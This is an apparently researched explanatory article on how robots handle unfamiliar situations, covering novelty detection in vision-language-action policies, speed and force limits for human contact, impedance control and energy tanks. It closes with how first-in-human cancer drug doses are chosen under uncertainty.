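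A robot that follows the rule is often slower than it needs to be, because the space just out of sight may well be free. Richter trained a model to predict collisions beyond the visible range, and the resulting planner navigated without collisions at up to twice the speed of conventional planners. At twice its limit, the car in the example would need about 67 m to stop, more than three times the distance it can see, so its safety would depend on the prediction being right. Richter's planner therefore returns to safe behaviour in situations it was not trained for.

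### How current robots measure novelty

A robot arm may have a full view of the objects on a kitchen counter and still be unable to handle them. Many recent arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a network already trained on images and text. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction, such as putting a peach on a plate, and outputs a short sequence of movements. It is trained on human demonstrations but does not normally indicate whether the current scene resembles them, so researchers have added separate measures of novelty.

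One approach is to compare the current scene with normal runs. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) takes the model's internal state just before it outputs an action and computes the Mahalanobis distance between that state and the average of normal runs. This distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction, so a deviation of 2 is large if normal runs vary by 0.5 but small if they vary by 10.

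*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation for the same purpose. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network tends to reproduce them poorly on unfamiliar observations, so the size of its error serves as the novelty score.

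Their detector also samples many sequences of the robot's intended actions for the same scene and measures how scattered they are. They use entropy for this, because it stays low if the actions fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleadingly high if, for example, the robot was sure it could pass a vase on either side. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues, however, that the spread of one model's predictions mostly reflects noise in the data rather than a lack of data.

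*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares separately fine-tuned copies of a model, usually two, to isolate the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. These models produce an action by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards a plausible movement. The score adds up the squared differences between the copies' directions at each step, with more weight on later steps. Like Kahn's ensemble, it relies on disagreement among networks, so it could also miss real uncertainty when the networks agree, a problem Young identified.

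*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) measures how unstable a robot's actions are. It cautions that one of its measures may overestimate uncertainty when a robot moves steadily at high speed. A robot that used this measure to decide when to slow down would sometimes be reacting to its own speed. Lyu and colleagues tested three such measures. All three separated failed from successful runs well for one vision-language-action model, but none did better than chance for another.

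### Missed failures and false alarms

A detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A common method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs, for example so that at most 5% of similar runs cause a false alarm. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, so it does not cover successful runs in unfamiliar situations. It also does not limit the number of missed failures.

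The 2025 detector of Römer and colleagues can raise an alarm either when both of its scores are high or when at least one is. The results below are for three versions of the detector, averaged over five tasks in simulation and on real robots.

| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, stricter threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% |
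| Either score high, more sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% |

Suppose that 10 out of 100 runs would fail. The version in the middle row would then give about 9 correct alarms and 31 false ones. A robot that slowed down at every alarm would slow down in about 40 runs to guard against 9 failures. That may be worthwhile near people, but it is hard to justify in a warehouse where a failure means a dropped box.

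Many of the false alarms arise because a novel scene need not be dangerous. In tests by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, two detectors of unfamiliar observations raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. The researchers' own measure of disagreement did so in 19%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, was 72%, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures.

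Performance also varies greatly between tasks. Lyu and colleagues report the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tasks they held back from calibration, their distance measure reached 0.965 in one simulated set (LIBERO-Object) and 0.581 in another (LIBERO-Spatial). They add that the measure may miss failures that look much like the demonstrations. An example could be a gripper that closes a centimetre to the side of a handle.

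Autoencoders have a similar weakness. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) compared several detectors for robots that navigate by camera. Those that relied on reconstruction struggled to detect blocked paths that had few visual features, probably because a blank wall is easy to reconstruct. One of them also raised false alarms at finely detailed surfaces. A robot that used such a detector to decide when to slow down might therefore slow more for an unfamiliar carpet than for a wall.

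### Responses other than slowing down

A robot that detects novelty can choose a different action of normal size. Lyu and colleagues have the VLA propose several action sequences for the same scene. A second network estimates how far each one is from what a human demonstrator would have done, and the robot executes the one with the lowest estimate. This raised the success rate in simulation from 56% to 73%. Picking a proposal at random gave 57%, so generating extra proposals helped little by itself. Averaging the proposals gave 66%.

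The same system pauses the robot if the scene looks abnormal. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with tasks at the edge of its reach. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in protective stop ended all 20 trials. With it, the protective stop ended 4 trials, and the monitor halted the other 16 before the arm got into trouble. The robot stopped in every trial either way, so the benefit was that most stops came earlier.

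A milder response is for the robot to take a new image before it finishes its current batch of movements. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncertainty of the movements to choose how many the robot executes before the next image. The method computes the average uncertainty of the first movement, the first two, the first three and so on, and the robot stops before the sharpest rise in that average. If the averages are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0, the robot executes three movements.

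The gains were small. In simulated tasks with displaced objects, the success rate was 49.2%, compared with 47.2% when the robot always executed ten movements. At the largest displacement, it was 11.7% instead of 10.2%. A new image helps little if the robot has not learned how to respond to it. On the simulated RoboCasa tasks, two earlier adaptive methods did worse than always executing 25 movements.

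One of these earlier methods, Adaptive Action Chunking, measures the scatter among 20 sampled sequences, so it can count a choice between two good options as uncertainty. In a task where the robot could start with either of two coffee pots, Ben-Ami and colleagues' method matched the older method's success rate with 14.7% fewer decisions. Sampling also takes time. The older method needed 583 milliseconds for each sequence and the new one 204, compared with 68 without any uncertainty estimate. On a moving robot, this delay would be part of the reaction time in the stopping-distance rule. At 1.6 m/s, a robot that waits 583 milliseconds instead of 68 travels about 0.8 m further before it can respond.

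The robot can also retreat or turn. Wang and colleagues' system locates the part of the image that makes it unfamiliar. If that part is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it retraces its recent movements, going back through places where it was safe a moment ago. After a set number of failed attempts, it calls for help. With this system, a four-legged robot completed a 300 m route through and around buildings without human intervention.

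*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) likewise argues that an uncertain robot should not always stop. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot can ask the user what they meant. If none of its proposed actions would work, it can ask for more training. Doing the same action more slowly would not solve either problem.

### When slow motion is itself unfamiliar

Few recent systems adjust a robot's speed according to how unfamiliar its surroundings are. *RePace* (2026) compares six methods for making robot policies faster, including its own. Their speeds depend on such things as the complexity of the motion, the opening and closing of the gripper, or a user's choice, but not directly on unfamiliarity. One of them, TempoVLA, lets a user or a vision-language model control the speed while the robot works, so the vision-language model could in principle slow the robot down in an unfamiliar scene.

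It is uncertain whether slowing down would help, because a policy that imitates people also learns their pace. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) changes the speed of trained policies without retraining them. The simplest way to change a robot's speed is to split each movement into smaller ones to slow it down, or to skip some movements and enlarge the rest to speed it up. The paper compares this approach with its own method on four real tasks, including stacking a cube and pouring almonds. At normal speed, the policies succeeded in 93.8% of attempts.

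| Requested speed | Success, simple method | Actual speed | Success, FreeSpeed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 0.25× | 90.0% | 0.40× |
| 0.3× | 66.2% | 0.37× | 93.8% | 0.47× |
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 0.57× | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 2× | 72.5% | 1.66× | 97.5% | 1.44× |
| 4× | 25.0% | 1.93× | 91.2% | 1.75× |

With the simple method, the robot failed more often the more it slowed down. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the images the policy receives. Smaller steps produce more closely spaced views than those in the demonstrations, and the policy may respond with worse actions, which lead to even less familiar views. In one simulated task, they measured how far the robot's observations were from the most similar training examples. When double speed was requested, the typical distance was 1.68 times that at normal speed with the simple method and 1.09 times with FreeSpeed. The trend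 was the same at 0.3× speed.

FreeSpeed adjusts the step length according to how sharply the planned path turns. It computes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between successive movements, which is 0 on a straight path and 1 at a right angle. On straight stretches the robot moves at almost the requested speed, and where the path turns it stays closer to its original step length. The sharpest turns tend to occur when the robot grasps or places an object, so a robot told to slow down does so least at the most delicate moments. However, the demonstrators had typically already slowed down at those moments.

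FreeSpeed outperforms the simple method even at similar actual speeds, so its advantage doesn't come only from slowing the robot less than requested. It succeeded in 90.0% of attempts at an actual speed of 0.40×, while the simple method succeeded in 66.2% at 0.37×.

These figures measure success, not harm, and a slow arm that misses the plate will often do less damage than a fast one. Slowing down also did not always reduce success. With the simple method, success on one simulated task rose from 64% at normal speed to 82% at a requested half speed, while success on another fell from 80% to 38% at 0.3×.

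The results suggest a risk for any imitating robot that slows down when its novelty score rises. Slower motion could make its observations less familiar, which would raise the score and slow the robot further. Hu and colleagues did not test this, since the requested speed in their experiments did not depend on novelty. Kahn's robots are less exposed to this because their collision model takes the planned velocity as an input and because they start out slowly, so they learn about low speeds early. Designers could give an imitating robot a similar advantage by training it at several speeds, as TempoVLA does, before letting it slow down in unfamiliar places.

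## How can a robot limit the force of a contact it did not expect?

A robot will sometimes touch something it did not know was there, however slowly it moves. The force of the initial impact depends mainly on the robot's mass and speed. The robot then pushes against the object, with a force that depends on what its controller does when the arm can't reach its target. The robot can limit both forces without detecting anything new, by moving slowly and letting its arm give way like a soft spring. But a soft arm also gives way to unexpected loads, and people tend to stiffen their arms when they meet unfamiliar forces.

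### Making the arm behave like a spring

A conventional position controller treats any distance from its target as an error to remove. Many have an integral term, which adds up the error over time and increases the motors' effort until the error is gone. If a wall blocks the arm from its target, the error remains, so the arm pushes harder until its motors reach their limit.

Neville Hogan proposed an alternative, impedance control, in 1985. The controller sets the relation between motion and force, so that the arm behaves like a mass tied to its target by a spring and a damper. In the simple version that Hogan and Buerger (2005) describe in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, the motors produce a force

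F = K·(x₀ − x) + B·(v₀ − v),

where x and v are the position and velocity of the arm, x₀ and v₀ are those of the target, K is the stiffness and B is the damping. The target may lie somewhere the arm cannot go, such as inside a wall. The arm then comes to rest against the wall, and the spring determines how hard it presses.

Suppose the wall stops the arm 5 cm short of its target. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the arm presses with 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg object, but with 200 N/m it presses with only 10 N. Lower stiffness reduces the force even if the robot doesn't detect the wall or recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, so it doesn't depend on a novelty detector, which can miss failures or raise false alarms. The force still grows with the distance to the target. If the target moves to 50 cm behind the wall, even the softer arm presses with 100 N, so the designer also has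 to limit how far the target can get from the arm.

A load stretches the same spring. If the arm picks up a cup that weighs 1 kg more than expected, gravity pulls it down with about 10 N of extra force.

| Stiffness | Force on a wall 5 cm short of the target | Sag under an unexpected load of 10 N |
|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 10 N | 5 cm |
| 500 N/m | 25 N | 2 cm |
| 2,000 N/m | 100 N | 0.5 cm |

An arm that sags by 5 cm may hit the edge of the shelf with the cup. Using a tool also requires a minimum stiffness. Hogan and Buerger give the example of a rigid stick pushed against a surface. The stick tends to tip sideways, and this tendency grows with the pushing force. In a simple model, the sideways stiffness of the hand has to exceed the pushing force divided by the length of the stick. For a 20 cm screwdriver, the minimum is 100 N/m at a push of 20 N and 500 N/m at 100 N. A robot that softened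 its arm to 200 N/m because the screw was unfamiliar would lose control of the screwdriver at 40 N.

### How fast may a robot hit a hand?

The force of the impact depends mainly on how heavy the arm is and how fast it was moving, and the stiffness setting has little effect. When an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand that cannot move away, the force peaks after about 18 milliseconds. If the peak is 140 N, the arm has moved less than 2 mm since first contact. Over that distance, even a stiffness of 2,000 N/m changes the controller's force by less than 4 N.

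For factory robots, the international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 turns this into a speed limit. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the standard absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, and became a harmonised standard in the European Union in September 2026. One mode it allows, power and force limiting, lets a robot touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. The contact can be transient, where the body part can recoil, or quasi-static, where the robot may clamp the body part against something.

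DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives a force limit for hands and fingers of 140 N when they are clamped and 280 N in a free impact. For the face, the limit is 65 N in both cases.

To get from force to speed, the standard treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness k between the robot, with effective mass m_R, and the body part, with effective mass m_H. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula step by step. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the tissue until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the compression is greatest, and the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½·μ·v², where

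μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring under a force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the maximum speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k·μ).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's stiffness and effective mass for each body region. The hand and face both have a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, but the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and the face 4.4 kg. Under the specification, a robot's effective mass is its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. A KUKA iiwa, a light arm with about 20 kg of moving parts, therefore has an effective mass of about 10 kg when it carries no payload.

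| Contact | Force limit | μ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that can recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Clamped hand, first half second | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.32 m/s |
| Clamped hand, after that | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Face that can recoil | 65 N | 3.06 kg | 0.14 m/s |

A clamped hand cannot move, so the formula treats its mass as infinite and μ equals the robot's mass. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) give the same two speeds for this robot and a clamped hand in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*.

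How fast a robot may move depends on which body part it could hit and whether that part can move away, and these are the facts it is least likely to know about an unexpected contact. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot may move more than ten times as fast if it can tell that only an arm or torso is within reach and that neither can get trapped. Without that knowledge, it has to assume that it will hit a face that cannot move away.

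The specification accounts for clamping only by lowering the force limit. It does not change the mass of the body part. For the hand in the example, this gives a permitted speed of 0.68 m/s. If the hand is against a table, the peak force at that speed is 588 N, more than four times the limit. A robot in an unfamiliar workspace should therefore assume that the hand cannot move.

If the robot carries an unknown extra payload of 5 kg, the speed limit drops from 0.16 to 0.13 m/s for a clamped hand, but only from 1.36 to 1.35 m/s for a free hand, because a free hand is light and bounces away with or without the extra mass.

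The shape of what the robot is holding can matter more than its weight. DGUV also limits the pressure on the back of the non-dominant hand to 190 N/cm² during clamping. An edge that touches 0.5 cm² of skin reaches this pressure at 95 N if the pressure is even, so the speed limit for a clamped hand drops to 0.11 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, but this holds only until the force limit becomes stricter than the pressure limit, at about 0.74 cm² for this hand.

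### How reliable are the contact limits?

The pressure limits come from a study that measured the pressure at which each of 100 people began to feel pain. DGUV explains that the limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too minor for the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. ISO said in the original specification that it expected the values to change.

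Experiments suggest that the speed formula is often too strict. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions between three robots and a force gauge that imitated a hand. In some cases, robots moving at up to four times the prescribed speed stayed within the force limits. The results depended on the direction of impact, the type of emergency stop and the robot's reaction to the collision. The researchers therefore recommend measuring the forces in each workplace, which is not possible for a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar one.

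Padding works from the first moment of contact and needs no sensor. A soft cover lowered the force of transient collisions by about 40%. A 16 mm cushion is calculated to absorb about 0.38 joules before it is fully compressed, three times as much as a clamped hand may absorb at 140 N. This raises the robot's speed limit for contact with a clamped hand from 0.16 to 0.32 m/s.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using impedance control to make the arm behave as if it were lighter, which would also permit higher speeds. If a 10 kg arm behaved like a 5 kg one, the speed limit for contact with a clamped hand would rise from 0.16 to 0.23 m/s. But the motors would have to respond well within the 18 milliseconds before the force peaks, and Hogan and Buerger warn that a robot's inertia is hard to overcome by control.

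*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which keeps the robot slow even when nobody is near. Some systems therefore limit contact forces only when a person is close, and otherwise rely on staying far enough away to stop before contact.

The limits also apply only to some robots and settings. ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, household robots and any setting open to the public, so a robot helper in a private home falls outside the standard. In factories, the limits appear in an informative annex, which is not binding, although Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025* describes them as the industry benchmark.

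### Staying stable against unknown objects

A robot that moves slowly and pushes gently can still begin to shake when it touches something. Hogan and Buerger give two examples of controllers that are stable in free motion but unstable in contact. The first is a position controller with an integral term that moves a mass m against friction b. It is stable if its integral gain is below b·K_P/m, where K_P is the gain on the current error. When the robot grasps an object of mass m_e, the limit falls to b·K_P/(m + m_e). A robot with its integral gain at 80% of the original limit becomes unstable when it picks up an object with more than a quarter of its own mass. In the second example, a slightly flexible robot uses a force sensor to improve its response to contact. When it touches a 100 N/m spring, its oscillations grow almost eightfold per second.

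A passive robot can never give its surroundings more energy than it has stored or received from them. Walls, cups, springs and other inert objects are passive too. When a passive robot touches one of them, the two can only pass energy back and forth, so their total energy cannot grow and the contact stays stable. If a robot is not passive, contact with some spring or mass will make it unstable.

This guarantee is useful in unfamiliar situations because it doesn't depend on a model of the object or data on similar ones. It holds for any inert object, however heavy or stiff, but not for anything with its own source of energy, such as another robot or a person who pushes back.

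Passivity does not limit force either, because a passive robot can in principle be infinitely stiff. A passive system, such as a drawn crossbow, can also release a large store of energy very quickly, which is why Zanella and colleagues call the belief that passivity equals safety a common misconception.

### Energy tanks

A spring with a fixed stiffness is passive, but a controller that changes its stiffness may not be. A spring of stiffness K compressed by a distance x stores ½·K·x² of energy. If the arm in the wall example raises its stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m while it presses on the wall, the stored energy rises from 0.25 to 2.5 joules, and the motors supply the difference. A learned policy that stiffened the arm during every contact and softened it afterwards could keep feeding energy into its surroundings.

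An energy tank prevents this by tracking in software how much energy the controller may add to the robot. The tank starts with a fixed amount. The software subtracts any energy the controller adds to the robot and can credit any energy the controller takes back. Once the tank is empty, the controller can add no more. With 1 joule in the tank, the arm against the wall could raise its stiffness to 1,000 N/m but no further. The software needs only forces and motions to calculate the energy, so the method works for any controller, including a neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, combined such a tank with reinforcement learning in simulation.

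*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses an energy tank to enforce the contact limits directly. The 140 N limit for a clamped hand corresponds to 0.13 joules. In free motion, the robot's kinetic energy and the energy in the tank add up to a constant, so a robot that starts at rest with 0.13 joules in the tank can never have more kinetic energy than that. At each step, the controller scales down the desired force, without changing its direction, just enough to keep the tank from running out. If someone pushes the robot and adds energy, a variable damper removes the excess.

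The tank has an advantage over the speed formula when the robot misjudges its own mass, for example because it has unknowingly picked up an extra 5 kg. With the formula, the robot would still move at 0.16 m/s and could press on a clamped hand with 171 N. With the tank, the same 0.13 joules would move the heavier arm at only 0.13 m/s on a level path, and the force would stay at 140 N. So far, Benzi and colleagues have shown this only in simulation.

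The tank's size is hard to choose for an unfamiliar task. Zanella and colleagues explain that a tank with too little energy can run out before the task is done, while one with too much never runs out, so it has no effect. They add that limiting total energy is not enough, because a sudden release can cause a dangerous movement. Many newer designs also limit how fast energy leaves the tank.

### Learning how soft to be

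An agent can choose its stiffness as part of its action. Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed this for reinforcement learning in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, known as VICES. At each step, the policy outputs a movement of the robot's hand and how stiffly to carry it out. They compared this with other kinds of action on following a path, opening a door and wiping a surface. Policies using VICES learned from less experience and kept energy use low.

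Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, added energy tanks to this approach. Their robot has to find its way through a maze by touch alone. At each step it chooses how far to move, up to 3 cm in each of two directions, and how stiff to be along its path and across it, from 300 to 1,000 N/m. A 3 cm displacement therefore corresponds to a spring force of 9 to 30 N. During training, a contact force above 40 N ended the attempt.

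Some policies also trained with an energy budget, and one of these had a limit on how fast it could use energy. Each policy then ran in simulation under the conditions it had trained under.

| Limits during training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Force only | 100% |
| Force and a budget of 8 joules | 99% |
| Force and a budget of 4 joules | 91% |
| Force, a budget of 8 joules and a rate limit | 62% |

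Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last row to excessive caution. The rate limit discouraged the robot from changing its stiffness, and it did not explore the maze properly. Results also differed widely between training runs, which the average does not show.

All the policies were then tested under a common energy limit. Without a tank to enforce it, the policy trained only on force consistently exceeded the limit on the rate of energy use. With the tank, it succeeded, but it used up its energy faster than the policies trained under an energy budget. On a real arm, the policies trained with energy limits completed all nine of their runs, three for each policy. The one trained only on force failed one of its three runs by pressing too hard at a turn. Three runs per policy are too few to establish a difference in reliability. The tank guarantees the energy limit, but the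 results suggest that training with a budget also helps the robot complete the task within that limit.

Humanoid robots have to give way with their whole body without losing their balance. *SoftMimic* (2025) trains a single policy that takes a reference motion and a desired stiffness as inputs. The policy is rewarded for reproducing examples of the same motion yielding to a push. When the researchers pushed on the hands of a standing robot in simulation, the ratio of force to displacement followed the commanded stiffness over a wide range. *CompliantWBC* (2026) applies whole-body compliance to heavy humanoids, and *CompliantBot* (2026) learns it for several kinds of task interface.

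A policy like VICES chooses the stiffness from experience, so in an unfamiliar scene that choice can be as unreliable as its choice of movement. If the stiffness is commanded instead, the designer can set a value for unfamiliar situations in advance, but must know whether it should be low or high.

### Why people stiffen their arms

People often choose high stiffness. In *Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics Achieved By Combined Impedance Control and Inverse Dynamics Model*, Franklin, Osu and colleagues (2003) had volunteers reach while holding a robotic handle, which began without warning to push their hands off course. The volunteers first stiffened their arms by tensing all the muscles involved, including those that pull against each other, and gradually relaxed as they learned to predict the forces. They stiffened and then relaxed both when the forces only bent their path and when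 the forces made the movement unstable.

Stiffness is useful before one has learned what to expect because it resists a push from any direction, while a more specific correction requires knowing which way the push will go. With practice, people stiffen more selectively. In *The central nervous system stabilizes unstable dynamics by learning optimal impedance*, Burdet, Osu and colleagues (2001) used a handle that pushed the hand further sideways the more it strayed from a straight line, and volunteers learned to stiffen the arm mainly in that sideways direction.

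These experiments differ from the wall example in what was unfamiliar. The volunteers knew that the space in front of them was free but did not know what forces would act on their hands. A robot that reaches into a dark cupboard has a known load on its arm but might hit something it did not expect. Unknown forces call for a stiffer arm and unknown obstacles for a softer one, so a general novelty score is not enough to choose a stiffness. The choice depends at least on whether the uncertainty is about obstacles or loads.

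When the robot is uncertain about both, it can use a stiff spring with a limit on the force. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a maximum of 20 N, the arm sags by only 0.5 cm under an unexpected load of 10 N, yet it presses on the wall with 20 N instead of 100 N. The spring remains passive as long as its settings stay fixed, because its force depends only on how far it is stretched. But the arm gives way completely under any extra load above 20 N, so a designer has to decide whether dropping a heavy object is worse than pressing hard on an unknown one.

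Moving slowly can also make up for stiffness if the robot has a force sensor. An arm with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m whose target advances at 5 cm/s builds up force at 100 N per second once it is in contact. If it stops the target within a tenth of a second, it presses with about 10 N, the same as the soft arm. The robot must detect contact to do this, which is usually easier than detecting novelty. But stopping may not be enough if a hand is trapped. DGUV requires that people always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

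Hadjiosif and Smith (2015) found in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability* that people grip an object more tightly when its load has been more variable. Grip force was about three times as sensitive to the standard deviation of the load as to its average. Suppose an object needs an average grip of 5 N to keep it from slipping. With a margin of three standard deviations, a person would grip it with 8 N if the standard deviation is 1 N and with 11 N if it is 2 N.

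The cautious controller instead pushes less as its uncertainty grows. Its cost function penalises errors equally in both directions, but a grip that is slightly too weak drops the object, while one that is slightly too strong usually does no harm. With a fragile object that breaks at 10 N, however, the larger margin would crush it, and the smaller one is safe only if the robot knows the load well enough. Before deciding how hard to hold an unfamiliar egg, a robot could lift it a few millimetres above a soft surface and feel whether it slips.

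## How is a dose chosen when the drug or the patient is new?

The first people to receive a new cancer drug usually have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Too high a dose can harm them badly, and too low a dose wastes what may be their last chance of treatment. Their doctors don't know the highest safe dose, so they look for it by treating a few patients at a time and adjusting the dose. Statisticians have worked out how far below the best guess of that limit each dose should be, but their calculation relies on a model that can be wrong. In 2006, a dose far smaller than monkeys had tolerated almost killed six volunteers.

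### The search for the highest tolerable dose

A phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, usually looks for the maximum tolerated dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, define this as the dose at which a chosen share of patients, for example a third, have an unacceptably severe side effect. Doctors choose a larger share if the side effect is reversible and a smaller one if it could kill. The definition does not depend on whether the drug works. Side effects appear within one cycle of treatment, three to six weeks, while tumour shrinkage or longer survival can take months or years to show.

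The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose goes up only if all three of them tolerate it. If two or more of the first three have a severe side effect, the dose is too high.

The rule makes many mistakes because each decision rests on three to six patients. If a dose harms a third of patients, the doctors will still raise it 43% of the time, and if it harms half, they will raise it 17% of the time. If it harms only a fifth, so a higher dose would be acceptable, they will fail to raise it 29% of the time.

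The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from all doses so far to choose the next one. The doctors start with a curve that relates the dose to the probability of a severe side effect and update it after each patient. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated probability is closest to the target. This is close to certainty equivalence, since the doctors act on their best estimate even when it is very uncertain.

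### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks added a margin for uncertainty in 1998 with a method called escalation with overdose control, or EWOC. The doctors describe what they know about the maximum tolerated dose as a probability distribution, which they update after each patient. The next patient receives the dose x for which

P(maximum tolerated dose < x, given the data so far) = α,

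where α is a bound that the doctors choose. With α = 0.25, there is a one in four chance that the dose is too high.

Suppose the distribution is normal, with a mean of 60 mg and a standard deviation of 20 mg. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below its mean, so the next dose is 60 − 0.674 × 20 = 46.5 mg. If results from further patients reduce the standard deviation to 8 mg and leave the mean at 60 mg, the dose rises to 54.6 mg, because the doctors need a smaller margin below the mean.

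EWOC lowers the dose only because an overdose counts as worse than an underdose, whereas the cautious controller in the cup example pushed less because it was uncertain how strongly its push would work. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that the EWOC dose minimises the expected loss if the loss from each milligram too much is (1 − α)/α times the loss from each milligram too little.

| Bound α | Cost of 1 mg too much, relative to 1 mg too little | Dose, standard deviation 20 mg | Dose, standard deviation 8 mg |
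|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 60.0 mg | 60.0 mg |
| 0.25 | 3 | 46.5 mg | 54.6 mg |
| 0.05 | 19 | 27.1 mg | 46.8 mg |

In the top row, both errors are equally bad and uncertainty makes no difference. People grip an unpredictable load more tightly by the same logic, but in the opposite direction, because too little force is worse than too much.

A patient who receives exactly the maximum tolerated dose still has whatever risk of a severe side effect the doctors chose as their target, such as one in three, so the bound is not the share of patients who come to harm.

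Many trials begin with a low bound α and raise it as they gather data. A trial of the cancer drug R115777 at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia started at α = 0.3 and ended at 0.5. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328 mg per square metre of body surface. By then the doctors had stopped making any allowance for uncertainty, although their 95% interval for the tolerated dose still ran from about 160 to 536 mg per square metre.

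The protection also depends on the distribution the doctors start with. In the Fox Chase trial, they assumed the tolerated dose was equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 600 mg per square metre. They gave the first patient 60, which they judged safe. In this model, a good result at the lowest dose gives no information about where the limit lies, so the formula alone would give the second patient 222, or 3.7 times the first dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that with such a flat starting distribution, the estimate can take many patients to settle if the true limit is close to the first dose.

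### How the designs compare

In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a protocol that used EWOC for the drug OVI-117 and required accelerated titration instead. In this design, doctors treat one patient at each dose and may double the dose each time. After the first moderate side effect, they treat at least three patients at each dose and raise it by no more than 50%. If a third of the patients at one dose have severe side effects, the dose may not go up even if a statistical model recommends it.

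Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, responded by simulating a thousand trials of each design in each of nine scenarios. Rogatko is one of EWOC's inventors. In every scenario, EWOC gave more patients a dose within 15% of the true maximum tolerated dose. An average of 23% of patients had severe side effects under accelerated titration, while EWOC's target was 33% and its actual rate was usually slightly lower.

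Accelerated titration was therefore gentler on average, but it often gave patients too low a dose. Underdosing matters because some patients in phase I trials do respond to treatment. In a review of 460 phase I cancer trials that Rogatko and colleagues cite, 10.6% of the patients whose response was assessed had responded. When the starting dose was already at the limit, nearly half the patients had severe side effects under some versions of accelerated titration. EWOC exceeded its target in some scenarios where the risk rose only gradually with the dose.

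The FDA's limit on each increase is crude, but it is still useful because it works even when the model is wrong. The simulations used a flat starting distribution and α = 0.25, so the second patient received a dose a quarter of the way up the range. If the OVI-117 trial had used the same distribution for its range of 130 to 3,500 mg per square metre, the second dose would have been about 970, more than seven times the first. Under the FDA's rule, it could have been at most 260.

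Tighiouart and Rogatko report simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which EWOC gave fewer patients an overdose than the continual reassessment method did. However, EWOC with a fixed bound generally took longer to find the right dose than either the continual reassessment method or a version of EWOC whose bound rises.

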